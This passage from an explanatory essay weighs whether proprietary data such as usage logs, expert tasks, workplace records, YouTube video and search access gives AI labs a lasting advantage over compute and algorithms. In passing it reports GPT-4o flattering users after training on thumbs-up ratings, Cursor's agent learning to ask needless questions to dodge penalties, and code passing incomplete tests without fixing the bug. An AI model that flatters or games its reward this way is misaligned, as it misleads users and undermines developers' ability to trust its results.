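It can't train on all of the chats, since it leaves out business customers by default and lets other users opt out. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) points out that few laws directly govern what companies do with people's chats, so the companies' own promises matter a lot. Most of the messages would also be of little use for training agents, since the study found that only 4.2% concerned programming and most had nothing to do with work. A coding agent with far fewer users may collect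 better logs of long tasks than a chatbot with hundreds of millions.

### Tasks and ratings from paid experts

Paid experts supply data that users' logs lack. A lawyer might write a realistic request from a client, a good answer, and a list of points that any answer should cover, with a score for each. The lab can finetune its model on the answer or use the list to score the model's attempts. Experts also compare pairs of answers for preference tuning.

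Good experts are expensive. In November, recruiters were offering professionals $100 an hour or more, according to *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026). One of the largest suppliers is Mercor, which began in 2023 as a hiring tool. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from model developers, and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information and are reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). At $100 an hour, the contractors' share of about $410 million would buy 4.1 million hours, or roughly 4,000 people working full time for six months. The number of people would be higher if contractors earned less.

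A frontier lab can easily afford to pay experts for data. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for July to September 2026 was about 16 times what Mercor took in from all its customers in half a year.

Expert data is also hard to keep exclusive, because the same suppliers serve competing labs. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor* reports that Mercor also helps Nvidia develop open models. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that the founders of two competing suppliers, micro1 and Scale AI, have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive denied that the company was helping those clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

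A lab may own the tasks it commissions, but a rival can pay the same people to write similar ones. Even after Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, several other suppliers remained in business. The data can also be stolen. After hackers breached Mercor in March 2026, ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argued that such breaches threaten the advantage American labs get from specialised data.

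### Training environments

A training environment needs a starting point, a task, tools and a way of scoring the result. Code repositories already contain most of this. A developer can take a project as it stood just before somebody fixed a bug, give the model the bug report, let it edit and run the code, and then score the result with the tests that the real fix passed.

For office work, somebody has to build the equivalent. That might mean copies of an email program, a spreadsheet and an accounting system, filled with the records of an invented company, and a program that checks whether the model paid the right invoice. The scoring has to be accurate, or the model will learn the wrong behavior. For example, if the tests for a bug fix are incomplete, code that passes them without fixing the bug gets the full score.

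People who build environments told Epoch AI in early 2026 that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on this kind of training, according to TechSpot. At $1,000 each, that would buy a million tasks, and a model can attempt each one many times. Companies that supply experts are also moving into this business. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs environments, in July 2026 (Riley 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

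### Synthetic data for post-training

Besides rewriting web pages, models can write new tasks and worked solutions. This costs little more than the compute, but a model without guidance tends to repeat itself. The *Jagged* essay describes a quick test in which three out of four of Claude's short stories about a historic event were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria.

The essay recommends two remedies. Developers can give the model a source to work from, such as a Wikipedia article, which makes its output more varied and more accurate. They can also check the output and discard whatever fails, for instance by having a model write ten solutions to a programming problem and keeping those that pass the tests. Checking works best in mathematics and programming. The Qwen2.5-Math team gathered up to a trillion tokens of mathematical text, some of it synthetic, which is about a fifteenth of Llama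 3.1's corpus. In most sciences, checking an answer may require an experiment.

Synthetic data can also make a small amount of expert time go further. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) describes a project by the data company Snorkel AI and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Specialists wrote eight rules for sorting patients' records by HER2 status, which affects cancer treatment, and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model classified records with 93% accuracy. Its task was much narrower than a language model's, but by writing rules, the experts could label far more records than they could by reading each one.

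Labs often use benchmarks to find gaps in a model's abilities, then generate data to fill them. According to the essay, this can make a model good at the benchmark's style of question but disappointing in use, so a jump in test scores after training on synthetic data may overstate the improvement.

### The trade in workplace records

In 2025 and 2026, labs and their suppliers also began buying internal records from ordinary companies. Financial News' *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (2026) reports that The Information interviewed about 20 founders, brokers and advisers and found a surge in demand for chats, emails, meeting recordings and code histories.

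Failed companies' internal records are valuable because they show work in progress. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. The support ticket records the problem, the engineers discuss the cause in a chat, an email contains the solution, and the code repository shows the change. Together they show the steps of office work, as a repository shows the steps of programming.

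Mercor has been trying to buy data from start-ups that have closed or found a buyer. Warmly, which makes AI agents, announced in late June 2026 that the software company HubSpot would acquire it. Eight days later, Mercor emailed Warmly's founder, offering up to $300,000 for the start-up's chats, code records, documents and meeting transcripts. He turned down this offer and several similar ones. Protege, a company that arranges data sales, handled at least $100 million of deals in 2026 up to August, compared with about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

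Most sellers get much less than Warmly could have. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, began brokering data sales in April. It has handled more than 150 deals and expects to return over $10 million to founders by the end of the year, or less than $70,000 a deal. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) attributes these figures to MIT Technology Review. One founder got about $25,000 for his code and expected perhaps another $15,000 for documents and chats. According to WIRED, as cited in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), brokers' emails to potential sellers mention more than $45 billion in lab spending on private data, but the brokers have a reason to exaggerate.

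Google made the best-documented purchase. In August 2026 it won a bankruptcy auction for the records of Spirit Airlines, which had stopped flying in May. Bomey's *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reports that Mercor made the next-highest bid, $7.5 million. The sale covers about 100 million emails, 500 million chat messages and 20.6 million documents, and it still needed the judge's approval on November 11, according to Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026).

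If an email has 200 tokens, a chat message 20 and a document 1,000, the records contain about 50 billion tokens. That is only 0.3% of Llama 3.1's corpus, and the price works out to $200 per million tokens, so Google is very unlikely to have wanted the records for their volume. The contract also requires whoever removes the personal information to preserve the links between records (Constantin, 2026, *Spirit Airlines data*). Without those links, nobody could follow a problem from a complaint to its solution.

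Google stores far more business email than Spirit wrote, but can't train on it without its customers' permission. A start-up with enough money could have bid for Spirit's records. It is still uncertain whether such records improve a model. Surge AI uses bought records to build environments, but MIT Technology Review found that no company had published a test comparing real workplace data with the alternatives.

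### When more users make a better model

Usage logs are harder for a rival to buy than expert tasks or a bankrupt company's email, so they offer the best case for a lasting advantage. The logs would help a lab improve its model, and a better model would attract more users, who would produce more logs. *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, a 2020 Harvard Business Review article by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, examines when such a loop works, as does their later formal model.

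One condition is that lessons from one customer improve the product for others, which Hagiu and Wright call across-user learning. Within-user learning improves the product only for the customer who supplied the data. For example, an assistant that remembers how one company names its files makes that company less likely to leave but doesn't attract other customers.

Another condition is that returns don't level off. Hagiu and Wright contrast smart thermostats, which need only a few days to learn a household's habits, with driver-assistance systems, where rare situations on the road keep extra data useful for a long time. Suppose a product's quality approaches a ceiling according to

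$$q(n) = \frac{n}{n + k}$$

where n is the number of logged sessions and k is the number that takes it halfway. With k at 1 million, a firm with 100 million sessions reaches 99% of the ceiling and a rival with 10 million reaches 91%. Once both have ten times as many sessions, the firms are at 99.9% and 99%. The leader still has ten times the data, but its lead has shrunk from eight points to less than one. If quality instead rose by a fixed amount with every doubling, a tenfold advantage in data would keep its full value. Coding has many rare problems, so its ceiling may be a long way off, but nobody outside the labs has measured the curve.

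The loop also fails if rivals can copy the improvement without the data.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, is a good test of how much user data helps because it has trained models on its own usage. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types. In September 2025 Cursor said that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day and that it was training the model continually, rewarding it when users accepted a suggestion and penalizing it when they rejected one. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Part of that gain came from learning when not to make a suggestion, which helps users but is only a modest improvement in the model's ability.

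Cursor described a similar process for its coding agent, Composer, in March 2026. It could release a retrained version about every five hours. In a live comparison, users kept about 2% more of the agent's edits and sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies. In one of the training's failures, the model learned to ask unnecessary questions because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written.

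These gains come from across-user learning, and competitors without comparable traffic would struggle to reproduce them quickly. But Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot had pretrained. Cursor's logs improved that model, though apparently not enough to replace the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Cursor continued to offer. Elon Musk has since taken control of Cursor, which may give his Grok models coding data that posts on X could not supply.

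The labs' terms limit how a company like Cursor can use its traffic to train models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models. Cursor may therefore hold millions of records of Claude's coding work that it cannot use to train a rival, unless it has a separate agreement. Cursor's users can also switch on a privacy mode that keeps their code out of training, and Cursor has said that about half of them do. Labs that run their own coding tools avoid part of this problem, which gives them one reason to compete with their customers.

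More feedback can even make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o partly with a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. It concluded that the ratings had weakened another reward that had limited this tendency. Users had preferred answers that served them badly, so more of the same ratings would have made the problem worse.

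### How distillation spreads an advantage

A rival can also distil the finished model by sending it many requests and training on the answers. Strictly speaking, distillation uses the probabilities the first model assigns to each token, but training on the text alone works surprisingly well. The *Jagged* essay argues that a lab that sells access to its best model therefore cannot stay ahead for long, however much it paid for the original data.

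In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price then for a strong model's output, that would cost $1.5 million, a tiny fraction of what labs pay for expert data. Far fewer tokens can be enough, since developers have distilled DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with around 4 billion.

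R1 also shows how much of an ability survives. DeepSeek used its output to train smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family, and Epoch AI compares their scores on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians (AIME), a broader set of competition problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
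| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller models kept most of R1's ability on MATH but lost much more on the harder tests. Epoch AI concludes from this and other patchy evidence that distillation might let a lab match a broad set of abilities with several times less compute. It doubts that distillation would make up for a tenfold compute shortage, roughly what many Chinese labs face.

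Labs can also protect themselves by keeping their strongest models private or selling them only to chosen customers. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, but competitors released similar models within months. Epoch AI expects labs that distil to also need their own training environments, because models learn to handle long tasks largely through trial and error. The *Jagged* essay leaves open whether simpler training on recorded attempts might eventually be enough.

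The rankings in autumn 2026 suggest that distillation passes on only part of the leading labs' advantage. If it narrowed the gap as much as the essay claims, Moonshot, one of the firms accused of it, should have been close to the frontier. In late October its Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 13 points behind Google's leading model on the Artificial Analysis index.

Distillation probably also transfers some advantages more easily than others. A problem-solving method shows up in thousands of answers, whereas an obscure fact appears only if somebody asks for it. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's small "mini" models often do worse on tests that need a lot of recall. An archive of rare facts would therefore be harder to copy through distillation than coding skill, the kind of ability labs pay experts and environment builders to improve.

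## Video, speech and current information

Video is the strongest case for the value of proprietary data, because a developer has few places to get billions of videos. Distillation can copy much of a coding skill, and anyone can buy textbooks. The scarcity of video favours Google, which owns YouTube, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin. Firms with large services also have information that changes by the minute, such as news pages, posts and emails, but a model can read this information while it answers, without having trained on it.

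### Why video is harder to replace than text

YouTube has about 20 billion videos, according to CNBC's *Creators say they didn't know Google uses YouTube to train AI* (2025). No public video archive comes close to that size, whereas anyone can download Common Crawl's web pages. YT-Temporal-1B, a research dataset, covers about 20 million YouTube videos, or one in a thousand. Hwang, Shen and colleagues could get only about 17 million of them for a Meta study, *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026), because the rest had gone offline.

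Video files are also huge. At one gigabyte per hour, the 263 million hours of video that people upload to YouTube in a year would take up 263 million gigabytes. Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, would take up 60,000 gigabytes. Downloading a year of uploads over a 100-gigabit connection would take about eight months. A frontier lab could afford that, but YouTube's terms forbid it, and YouTube controls the servers.

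These barriers raise rivals' costs and legal risk but don't keep them out completely. OpenAI transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos, and Meta's researchers trained on YouTube clips. But even millions of videos are a tiny fraction of what Google has.

The size of the archive may matter more for video than for text. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues from Meta and New York University fitted scaling laws to models that learned from text and visual data together. They found that vision needed far more data than language, while language benefited more from a larger model.

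Speech is probably easier to replace. Developers can transcribe it to train models on text, or use the sound to train models that talk or add soundtracks to video. A million hours of audio adds little to a text corpus when transcribed, but it may be plenty for teaching a model to speak.

### What Google has confirmed about YouTube and Veo

Google confirmed in June 2025 that it trains AI models on YouTube videos. CNBC had reported that these included Gemini and Veo 3, a model that generates video with sound. Google uses only part of the archive and hasn't said how much, but even 1% would be 200 million videos, about 12 times as many as Hwang and colleagues could get.

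YouTube creators can't opt out of having their videos used to train Google's AI, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'*. Google therefore faces fewer restrictions on YouTube videos than on web pages, whose publishers can at least use Google-Extended. In 2024, Google staff described a limit on Gemini's use of YouTube. Google may have relaxed that limit since, or its staff and TheWrap may have been referring to different sets of videos.

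Google hasn't published a comparison of Veo trained with and without YouTube, so nobody outside the company can measure how much the archive contributes. The available evidence comes from comparing Google's video models with those of firms that have no such archive.

### Who leads in video generation

Most rankings of video models come from blind votes. A user sees two videos that different models made from the same prompt and picks the better one, and the site converts the votes into Elo scores, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is d points ahead should win this share of votes against the other:

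$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 85 points means winning about 62% of the time, and a lead of 3 points is practically a tie.

Arena (2026) runs one of these votes. Artificial Analysis runs others, including its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* and *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. The source for its August text-to-video scores is *Best AI Video Model in August 2026* (2026), a blog post by invideo, which sells video tools. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, scores models on set tasks, so its numbers are on a different scale.

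| Ranking, 2026 | Google | ByteDance | Best firm without a large video platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text to video, March 6 | 1,381 (1st) | Outside the top 12 | OpenAI, 1,367 (4th) |
| Arena, text to video, May 12 | 1,372 (3rd) | 1,457 (1st) | OpenAI, 1,368 (4th) |
| Artificial Analysis, text to video, June | 1,094 (4th) | 1,211 (joint 1st) | OpenAI, 1,080 (9th) |
| Artificial Analysis, image to video, August | 1,182 (3rd) | 1,191 (1st) | MiniMax, 1,184 (2nd) |
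| Artificial Analysis, via invideo, text to video, August | 1,245 (1st) | 3rd | MiniMax, 1,242 (2nd) |
| SuperCLUE, image to video, October | 67.4 (2nd) | 64.6 (5th) | MiniMax, 71.5 (1st) |

Google or ByteDance came first in five of the six rankings. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ranked first on two Arena boards on November 5, according to DoNews. Among other platform owners, Kuaishou, which runs a Chinese short-video app, developed Kling, third on the June list. Alibaba, which tied with ByteDance on that list, owns the video site Youku, though Youku is much smaller than YouTube or Douyin. Data-rich firms have a better record in video than in language models, which fits the view that video archives help.

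But MiniMax, a start-up without a comparable platform, was within nine points of the leader on both August lists and won the October test. Its model, H3, is open-weight, so other firms can build on it. The October scores may overstate MiniMax's lead, because SuperCLUE gave a zero whenever a model refused a prompt, and ByteDance's and Google's models lost points for rules such as limits on showing real people. The results also don't show where MiniMax got its training videos. It may have collected them from the big platforms, in which case their archives were valuable but not exclusive.

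A large archive doesn't guarantee a good video model either. Meta has tens of billions of public videos, but none of the 23 models on the June list was Meta's. SpaceXAI, which has the videos on X, was eleventh, two points behind OpenAI.

The rankings also change much faster than the archives do. ByteDance went from outside the top 12 to first place on Arena in less than ten weeks, after it released Seedance 2.0, and by mid-November its best model was sixth, as IT之家 reported. TikTok and Douyin did not change enough in those months to explain such swings. New methods and release timing probably account for most of them, while the archives may help explain why the same few owners keep returning to the top.

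### Whether video improves language and reasoning

Video would matter much more in the competition over language models if training on it also made them better at writing, coding and reasoning. Researchers have tested this on small models and measured close to zero transfer to language.

Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of video. The second model predicted the next token in ordinary web text about as well as the first, or very slightly better. It did slightly worse on a collection of notes unlike its training text. In smaller runs with different mixtures, adding visual data barely affected language performance, while adding text made the models better at generating images.

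That comparison overstates the benefit of video, because the second model also used far more compute. Spending the extra compute on another 520 billion tokens of text should have lowered the loss by 0.02 to 0.04, according to the two versions of the Chinchilla formula. A lab that cares only about language and has good text to spare would therefore do better to train on that text than on video.

Hwang and colleagues took an existing language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and continued its training on raw YouTube clips. Software turned patches of each frame into "visual tokens", and the model learned to predict the next one, without any captions. They then gave this model and an unaltered copy the same training on pictures with questions and answers, and compared the results:

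| Average score | Original model | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 video tests | – | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| 10 image tests | – | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| 14 text tests | 51.4 | 48.0 | 48.9 |

Training on video clearly improved the model's understanding of pictures and films. Its apparent gain on text is mostly because later picture training lowered the model's scores less. Picture training cut the score on school maths problems from 73% to 50%, but only to 55% when the model trained on video first. The two models differed by 5.5 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks, which could be chance, since separate rounds of picture training from the same starting model differed by 11.7 points.

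The gains on images and video appeared within the first 30% of training, or about 47,000 of the 155,000 hours of clips, and then levelled off. People upload that much video to YouTube in an hour and a half. A larger archive would not have helped a model this small. Tong and colleagues' scaling laws suggest that larger models would keep learning for longer, but neither study tested a model near frontier size.

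Current methods may also be getting too little out of video. *How Important are Videos for Training Video LLMs?* (2025) found that models trained on text and still images could already reason about events over time, and pointed to a bottleneck in how models use video datasets. Google and ByteDance would have the most to gain if that bottleneck were removed.

Models learn some things better from video than from text. Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, compared video models with language models on visual puzzles, route planning and simple games, and the video models needed fewer examples to learn the tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes tests in which Veo 3 simulated buoyancy and solved mazes without training on those tasks. Tong and colleagues also trained models to predict what a robot would see after moving, and found that adding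 general video to the robot data helped more than adding the same amount of robot data.

These abilities could be very valuable for robots and for models that work with images, but they aren't evidence that a model trained on YouTube writes better code. Anthropic leads the Artificial Analysis index and reports no video or audio in its training data, so a lab can evidently reach the top without video, even if video improves language and reasoning.

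### Looking up current information

A model's training data ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its decision on remedies in the Google search case, gives the example of a model with data up to October 2024, which would have no information about Taylor Swift's engagement in 2025. Retraining takes weeks or months, so labs can't use it to keep a model up to date with daily news.

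Chatbots get current information through grounding, which publishers can refuse through Google-Extended. The model turns the user's question into search queries and sends them to a search engine. Software then adds text from the resulting pages to the question, and the model uses that text to write an answer, often with links. The model's parameters don't change, so it doesn't permanently learn anything from the pages.

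Good search results therefore improve a chatbot's answers without improving the underlying model. Their quality matters a lot because chatbots tend to treat what they find as fact. OpenAI was unhappy with the quality of outside search providers and asked Google for a partnership to ground its answers in Google's search results. Google declined, so OpenAI built its own index. Google agreed to supply search results to Meta.

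Google uses a system called FastSearch for its own models. According to the court's findings, it returns a short, ranked list of results based on signals from RankEmbed, one of Google's ranking models. It is faster than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are worse. Business customers can ground their own applications in search results through Vertex AI, but they get only information from the results, not the ranked list. The Gemini app also gets parts of other search features that outsiders don't, such as the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things.

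Google has a real advantage here, but its size is uncertain. Tech Policy Press' *US Court's Remedies Not Enough* suggests that grounding may need only a smaller set of good sites rather than Google's whole index. FastSearch supports this, since Google itself accepts weaker results in return for speed. PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy* reports that the user data Google must share with competitors includes the data behind RankEmbed.

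The court also found that Google's models had no distinct advantage in factuality over other firms' models in 2025. It relied on an expert witness for Google, which had an interest in playing down its lead. The government's expert declined to say whether Google's models were better.

Grok, which SpaceXAI has built into X, can search X's posts while it answers. This is most useful in the first minutes of an event, when witnesses are posting and news sites haven't yet published anything. It also helps with questions about what people on X are saying, which a rival can answer only from the posts it can reach. But early posts are often wrong, and a model that treats them as fact will repeat the errors. Live posts are also little help with other tasks, such as proving a theorem or fixing a bug.

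### Mail and calendars

The difference between a product and a model is clearest with personal data. Even the best model can't tell someone when their flight leaves if it can't see the email with the booking, but a much weaker model with access to that email can. Google and Microsoft already run mail and calendar services for huge numbers of people, so they are well placed to offer this kind of help.

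The assistant reads the email to answer the question but doesn't train on it, so its parameters don't change and other users gain nothing. The email would be nearly useless as training data anyway, because nobody else needs to know the departure time. Tests of model quality don't measure the advantage of having access to a user's email, because every model gets the same questions and none of those questions depends on a particular person's inbox.

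People may still choose an assistant based on its access to their personal data. OpenAI has said that it wants ChatGPT to become a "super assistant" that can help with any task. It doesn't need to own a mail service for that, because users can let ChatGPT or Claude read their Gmail and Google Calendar. Google has an advantage, though, because it preloads its assistant on some Android phones and sets the terms on which other firms' assistants can connect to its services.

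## Data compared with compute and algorithms

Data, compute and algorithms all affect a model's performance, so measuring the value of proprietary data requires separating it from the other two. The most systematic attempt is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated how much of the difference in test scores was associated with compute, release date and company. Among frontier models, compute was associated with by far the largest share. This is evidence against a decisive data advantage, but weaker evidence than it seems, because the study counts part of the effect of data as compute.

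### The regression

The test was MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. For each model *i*, the researchers fitted

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10}(c_i) + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

- **The left side** is the log-odds of the model's score *y*, after a correction for guessing. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and one of 80% has log-odds of 1.39.
- **β₀** is a constant.
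- **c** is training compute, which the researchers calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The slope β_c came out at 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That would take a model from 50% to 69%.
- **δ** is the effect of the release period, of which there are three. It represents progress that the whole field shared.
- **ν** is the company effect. Ten major developers each have their own, and it measures how much better their models score than those of small developers with the same compute and release period.
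- **ε** is whatever remains, which the researchers call the model effect.

Dividing any of the last three effects by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a compute factor. The effect for the latest period is 0.692, which gives a factor of 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from the end of 2024. Multiplying a model's actual compute by such factors gives its effective compute.

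Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores and company effects about 14%. Almost half was left over as model effects. The main estimates for company effects range from 14% to 18%, but the share reached 34% in one of the samples limited to major developers.

At the frontier, the researchers attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. They compared the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5:

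| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 |
| Model effect | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain, because it grew about 5,000-fold between the two models. The company line is OpenAI's effect minus Meta's, and it is positive even though Meta has billions of posts and OpenAI has no archive.

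This explains why the best model of 2025 beat the best model of 2023, but it is a much weaker explanation of why one lab beats another in the same month, when no lab has a 5,000-fold advantage. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale, by assuming that a model's score on a test depends on the difference between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. On that scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, while the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other. That is roughly four months of progress, and data could plausibly account for a gap of that size.

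### Where data enters the equation

Compute depends partly on the amount of text. If a firm trains the same model on twice as much text, *c* doubles, and the regression attributes the improvement to compute. This happens whether or not the text is new, so the study can't show whether the extra tokens came from a private archive, the public web or a second pass over the same text.

The other terms capture the effect of text quality. If most labs adopt better-filtered web text at about the same time, the gain appears in the period effect. If one firm has better text than its rivals for years, the gain appears in its company effect. If it uses that text for only one model, the gain appears in the model effect instead. Google's anonymised search queries, for example, would raise its company effect only if it had trained most of its models on them.

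Company effects also include everything else that a firm does consistently well. Alongside good datasets, the researchers list finetuning, engineering and the use of stronger models as teachers. Even so, the company effect is not an upper limit on the value of a firm's data, because the compute term includes the volume of that data, and a firm with excellent data and poor engineering could have a company effect of zero. Experiments on larger models also suggest that a firm with more good text gets more out of each extra chip, which the regression can't capture because it uses the same slope for every firm.

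The best evidence against proprietary data as the explanation is how much efficiency varies among models from the same company. After adjustment for compute, period and company, a model at the 90th percentile still used its compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. A search index or a video archive changes slowly, so it can't explain most of the difference between two models from the same company. Some of the variation may still come from data, since companies mix their training text differently for each model.

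### Company effects of data-rich and other firms

Companies with large data holdings do not have clearly higher company effects than other firms, as they should if those holdings were decisive. The last column converts each effect into compute, so a factor of 6 means that small developers would need six times as much compute for the same score.

| Developer | Large holding? | Company effect (standard error) | Compute factor |
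|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | 0.63 (0.20) | 6 |
| Meta | Yes | 0.54 (0.28) | 5 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Yes | 0.89 (0.75) | 13 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 1.41 (0.09) | 60 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Some | 0.67 (0.20) | 7 |
| OpenAI | No | 0.81 (0.69) | 10 |
| Anthropic | No | 0.74 (0.66) | 9 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.28 (0.22) | 2 |
| 01.AI | No | 1.07 (0.16) | 23 |
| Nvidia | No | 1.41 (0.07) | 61 |

Google and Meta have lower factors than OpenAI and Anthropic, and xAI has a higher one. The errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too large to rank those three. OpenAI's factor ranges from 1.4 to 79 within one standard error.

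The two highest factors probably have little to do with archives. Microsoft's open models from this period were mostly its small Phi models, which it trained largely on heavily filtered web pages and textbook-style synthetic text. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the smallest major-developer model to pass 15% on the test, by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger model's outputs. The study counts only 10^21.4 operations for Minitron 4B, about what that last step would take, so the regression apparently overstates Nvidia's efficiency by leaving out the compute used to train the larger model.

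A separate regression covers the 61 larger models from major developers, which are closer to the frontier. By its estimates, Google needed about 4 times as much compute as OpenAI for the same score, Meta needed about 31 times as much, and xAI needed roughly 40% less. The errors are again large, but by these estimates two of the three data-rich firms were less efficient than OpenAI among the larger models, which matter most here.

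### Limits of the regression

Compute is the least certain input. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't publish the size of their models, so the researchers relied on outside estimates for 16 models. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is 4 × 10²⁷ operations. According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate for any model in Epoch AI's database in December 2026 was about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released a year and a half after GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the compute the study assumes, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and the large negative model effect would shrink to about −0.5.

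When the researchers repeated their analysis without those 16 models, DeepSeek V3 became the best model of the last period, and compute contributed 1.5. Compute was still the largest component, though the components published for this check don't add up to the change in score. The slope for compute is also much lower among larger models, at 0.467. With that slope, 5,000 times the compute would add 1.7 to the log-odds, about two-thirds of the frontier gain.

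The sample of 809 models is less varied than it looks, because 770 of them share 211 base models. A second test, on competition mathematics, gave broadly similar results. Compute accounted for 75% of performance at the start and 73% at the end, but the spread within firms grew to 186-fold.

The bigger problem is that the data stop in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, because the researchers couldn't count the compute such models use while answering. Epoch AI has found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others. The regression therefore describes competition in pretraining better than competition in 2026, when expert tasks and training environments matter more.

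### Algorithmic progress

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by how much compute new methods save. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A lab trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If matching the new model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, the 2026 methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. Better training text would count toward that gain unless the lab kept its corpus the same, so estimates of algorithmic progress may also include the effect of better data.

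An influential estimate put the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated its sources. They took a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and swapped five kinds of component for older versions. Most of the newer versions saved less than half the compute. Combined with the switch from the LSTM, the Transformer's predecessor, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, much less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

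They found that the value of a method can depend on how much compute a developer has. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. They extrapolated that it would be about 77 times as efficient in the largest training runs of 2017. In their reconstruction, the switch to the Transformer and the later move to the Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale. These extrapolations go far beyond the scale they tested, since their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters.

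Both of those advances are public. If the pattern holds, a firm with more compute gains more from a published method than a rival with less, which makes it harder to treat compute and algorithms as separate advantages. The shift to the Chinchilla ratio was also partly about data, because it meant training on more text. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from better data selection at no more than threefold and considered it too uncertain to include. Ho and colleagues found faster algorithmic progress than earlier work had, though their result was broadly consistent with it.

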